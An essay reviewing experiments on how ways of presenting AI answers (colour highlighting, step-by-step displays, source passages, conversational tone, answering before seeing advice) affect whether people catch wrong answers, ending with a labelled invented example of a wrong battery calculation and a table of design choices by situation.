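Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose the better of two cars for deliveries, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 people used either ordinary web search or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up when the correct figure was with the seats down. On that pair, 93% of people with web search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. Nobody who received a wrong response queried the tool again, and the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

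The second experiment tested highlighting with 120 people. The tool used GPT-3, which outputs a probability for each word or number it writes. Measurements with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red, and one version also showed all other measurements in green.

| | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI tended to err | 26% | 53% | 58% |

On the two easier pairs, accuracy was high in all three groups, so highlighting seemed to do little harm when the AI was right. Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants with highlighting who began by asking for a full comparison, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the hard pair, compared with 5 of 24 on an easy one. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so on either pair. The extra questions took some time, but highlighting had no significant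 effect on ratings of reliability or of the search experience.

The experiment made errors easier to catch, because Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the hard pair. The red figures therefore tended to be wrong, and asking again usually produced the right ones. In ordinary use, a model may give a false figure with high confidence or repeat it when asked again. Even in this experiment, more than 40% of people who saw the highlighting chose the wrong car.

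*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also highlighted words by their probability, but without a clear benefit, possibly because its advice consisted largely of arguments. A low probability for a measurement may mean that the measurement is unreliable, but a word in an argument can have a low probability just because several other words would fit. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier work on code in which highlighting the parts that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts with a low probability.

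*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which the consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tested highlighting on a realistic work task. The participants were 140 research professionals at Accenture, according to Fortune (2024). They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

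One group saw a plain draft. A second group saw probable errors in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of things the prompt had asked for but the draft left out. A third group also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

| | Plain draft | Errors and omissions marked | Supported text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
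| Extra time, first and second summary | – | Not significant | 43% and 61% |

People with the plain draft missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people whose drafts had errors marked. Marking the supported text as well made the task take much longer and didn't help people find more omissions. MIT Sloan calls the two-colour version an optimal balance between accuracy and efficiency, which is a strong claim to base on a comparison of three versions. With fewer than 50 people in each group, a moderate increase in time could easily have gone undetected.

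The researchers made these highlights by combining algorithms with human judgement, so a fully automatic version would probably miss more errors and raise more false alarms. Although the list told people directly what was missing, they still overlooked about half of it. Their final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to the ChatGPT drafts.

Highlighting can also make readers less careful with everything it doesn't mark. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in web texts, said people may assume the remaining text is fine. The paper suggests showing the highlights only after people have read the text, but didn't test this. The Accenture researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but their article doesn't report separately how many of the unmarked errors people caught.

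### Highlights that made wrong answers more convincing

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. Each fact and its matching phrase had the same colour, which was meant to make the answer easier to check. They showed 63 students ten answers each to arithmetic and reading questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Half of all the answers were wrong. Some students saw the colours and others saw the same text without them.

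| | Without colours | With colours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| d′ (arithmetic) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| c (arithmetic) | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The colours mostly made students more willing to accept an answer, and students decided faster. The loss on wrong answers is more certain than the gain on right ones. If the published spreads are standard deviations across two groups of about 31 students, a rough calculation gives a p-value of 0.01 for the loss and 0.4 for the gain.

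Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right much more often than wrong. By their figures, the highlights raise accuracy when more than about 75% of answers are right. But if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer, the highlights could do harm even when the model is more accurate than that.

The colours in this experiment gave people a reason to trust the answer by linking it to facts in the question. But an answer can use every fact in the question and still combine them wrongly. The red highlighting in the car experiment, by contrast, gave people a reason to doubt a figure.

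### Interactive displays of reasoning

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people find mistakes more easily when they can move through the reasoning. They randomly assigned 125 university students to one of four displays of the same solutions to school mathematics problems. One display was plain text, and the other three were interactive, showing highlighted steps one at a time, lines of simple code, or a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the next. All three interactive displays kept the problem and a summary of its figures beside the solution and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

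| | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would score 90%, higher than any group's average. The first column therefore can't show whether a display helped students judge solutions or only made them more suspicious. Because each student saw only one right solution, the experiment also barely measured how much the displays hurt accuracy on right solutions. Whether students found the faulty step is better evidence, because they can't locate a mistake just by being suspicious.

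The differences between the interactive displays could be due to chance, as could the differences in time. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake. The separate comparisons with plain text are more informative, and all three favour the interactive displays.

These displays used colour too, but they helped people spot wrong solutions, whereas the colours in *HoT* made this harder. The tasks also differed. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit, asked students to identify the faulty step, and in most displays revealed one step at a time. Any of these conditions could have made students examine the calculation itself, so the displays may not help someone who only glances at a diagram.

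*HANSEL* (2026) tested an interactive tool for web agents, which are AI systems that browse websites for a user. The tool lets people inspect evidence selected from the pages the agent used. When the agent was right, participants submitted the right answer in 96.4% of trials with the tool and 89.3% without it. When the agent was wrong, they did so in 67.9% of trials with the tool and 60.7% without it. A good display should raise both rates, but these percentages fit groups of only 28 trials, which would make each gain two extra correct answers.

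### Evidence, checking tools and tone

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of supporting information. Participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the full article, another received the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third received an AI explanation.

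The rates for right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published averages, and so are d′ and c.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (arithmetic) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (arithmetic) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
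| d′ (arithmetic) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c (arithmetic) | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the AI explanation caught about half as many errors as people with passages. In 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, readers of the explanation would miss about 18 errors and reject one right answer. Readers of the passages would miss about six errors and reject 11 right answers. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was similar in all three groups, so the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers.

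The explanation may have been unusually harmful. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it seemed correct or not, but they had actually asked that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. Asking it to look for errors might have helped more, as AI-written critiques sometimes do.

The differences were largest for lists and summaries, where people with the full article judged more accurately than people with the AI explanation. They also did better than people with passages, though this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three paragraphs may leave out something the reader needs. For a single fact, such as the location of a study, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy.

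Who finds the evidence may matter too. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of true and false AI answers. People gave false answers lower ratings whether they were shown Google results or searched for themselves, but they gave true answers higher ratings only when they searched for themselves. Doing their own searches therefore seems to have helped them tell true answers from false ones.

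A checking tool does little for people who don't use it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a Penn State experiment by Liao and Sundar in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

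The chatbot had either a small warning icon, a button people had to press to check the information, an optional version of that button, or no checking tool. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. When the button was optional, nearly half of the participants pressed it. They may already have been more sceptical, which would exaggerate the optional button's effect. Because the experiment used only false information, it can't show whether a plainer tone or a checking tool would also make people doubt true answers.

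### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before the AI gives its own. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which covers designs that make people stop and think before they accept advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that such designs help with overreliance but are harder to use.

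Raees and Papangelis's review showed that most later experiments require every participant to answer before seeing the AI's advice, so they provide little evidence about whether doing so helps. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* used this design because its researchers thought that people who see advice immediately are less engaged and rely on it too much. The experiment couldn't test that assumption because no group saw the advice immediately.

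Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice still made many mistakes. On the law school questions, they got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% right after advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the AI had it, so they achieved about two fifths of the possible gain.

The main risk of answering first is that people defend their first answer against good advice. In the judgements that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who initially disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study by Cabitza and colleagues, which found that rejecting good advice was the more common and consequential failure with second-opinion systems. These results don't show that answering first caused the reluctance, but they are a reason to use it mainly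 where a missed error would be serious and the user knows enough to have a useful first opinion.

### A long wrong answer, rewritten

Suppose someone asks whether a 1,000 watt-hour power station, a large portable battery, can run a fridge through a 24-hour power cut. This invented answer is wrong:

> Yes, a 1,000 watt-hour power station should comfortably run your fridge for 24 hours. Some energy is lost when the battery's current is converted for household appliances, so it is sensible to plan on about 850 usable watt-hours. A fridge's compressor switches on and off through the day, so although it may draw 150 watts while running, the average for a family-sized model is nearer 60. Over a full day, that comes to roughly 720 watt-hours, which leaves enough to charge a phone or run a small lamp. Keeping the door closed will make the battery last longer.

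At 60 watts, a fridge uses 1,440 watt-hours in 24 hours, so the battery would run out after about 14. The next version contains the same mistake:

> Yes, the battery can run the fridge for 24 hours, with about 130 watt-hours (Wh) to spare.
>
> 1. The battery holds 1,000 Wh. After a 15% loss in conversion, 850 Wh are usable.
> 2. The fridge draws 60 watts on average, so it uses 60 × 24 = 720 Wh in 24 hours.
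> 3. That leaves 850 − 720 = 130 Wh.
>
> The least certain number is the 60 watts, which is typical for a family-sized fridge. Your fridge's energy label may give its use in kWh per year. Dividing that by 8.76 gives the average watts.

Showing the multiplication in step 2 is probably the most useful change. A reader of the long version has to think of multiplying 60 by 24, while a reader of the short version only has to notice that the result is wrong. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation made the mistake easier to see. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students found the faulty step more often when the solution appeared in separate steps. Both experiments used tasks that, like this one, have definite answers.

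The evidence for cutting the remarks about generators and lamps is weaker. Li and colleagues found that people caught more logical errors when a chatbot was less wordy, but Friedman and colleagues did not find this with the shortest outputs in their experiment. The rewrite keeps every step of the calculation because Park and colleagues found that people notice a missing step less often than a contradiction.

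A figure replaces the phrases "comfortably" and "a useful margin". Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment reported fewer errors when the text sounded confident, and those in the Penn State experiment found false claims more credible when they came from a more conversational chatbot. Neither experiment tested replacing phrases like these with a figure.

The note about the 60 watts is modelled on the car experiment, where red highlighting led people to check doubtful figures. The note could also mislead people, because the mistake is in the multiplication and not in the 60 watts. Someone who finds 60 watts on their label might stop checking, while someone who finds a different figure would have to redo the multiplication and would probably notice the mistake. The label is also evidence from outside the AI, like the source links in the Theta experiment and the passages in the study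 by Irons and colleagues.

The "yes" stays at the start because nobody has shown that moving it would help. Nor has anyone tested all these changes together.

### Choices for different situations

In the table below, "moderate" means at least one randomised experiment measured how well people judged answers or found errors. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect, mixed or observational. No way of presenting an answer has been tested often enough in ordinary use for the evidence to count as "strong".

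| Situation | Choice | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | A one-sentence answer with a link to a source | Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the Theta experiment | Moderate |
| Quick fact | Further detail only on request | Friedman and colleagues recommend it | Untested |
| Unfamiliar subject | Passages from the source in place of an AI's argument for its answer | People caught about 81% of errors with passages and 41% with the argument (Irons and colleagues) | Moderate |
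| Unfamiliar subject | A plain, less conversational tone | False health claims were less credible, but nobody tested true ones (McVerry) | Weak |
| High-stakes decision | Highlighting on doubtful parts, with a check against the original source | Accuracy on a misleading answer rose from 26% to between 53% and 58% (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Moderate if the highlighting is accurate |
| High-stakes decision | The user's own answer before the AI's | It may reduce overreliance, but people may then reject good advice | Weak |
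| Learning | Working shown in separate steps that the learner controls | Students found the faulty step in 79% of cases, against 66% with plain text (Zhou and colleagues) | Moderate for school mathematics |
| Learning | Shorter replies with concrete detail | Both went with better understanding in *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* | Weak |
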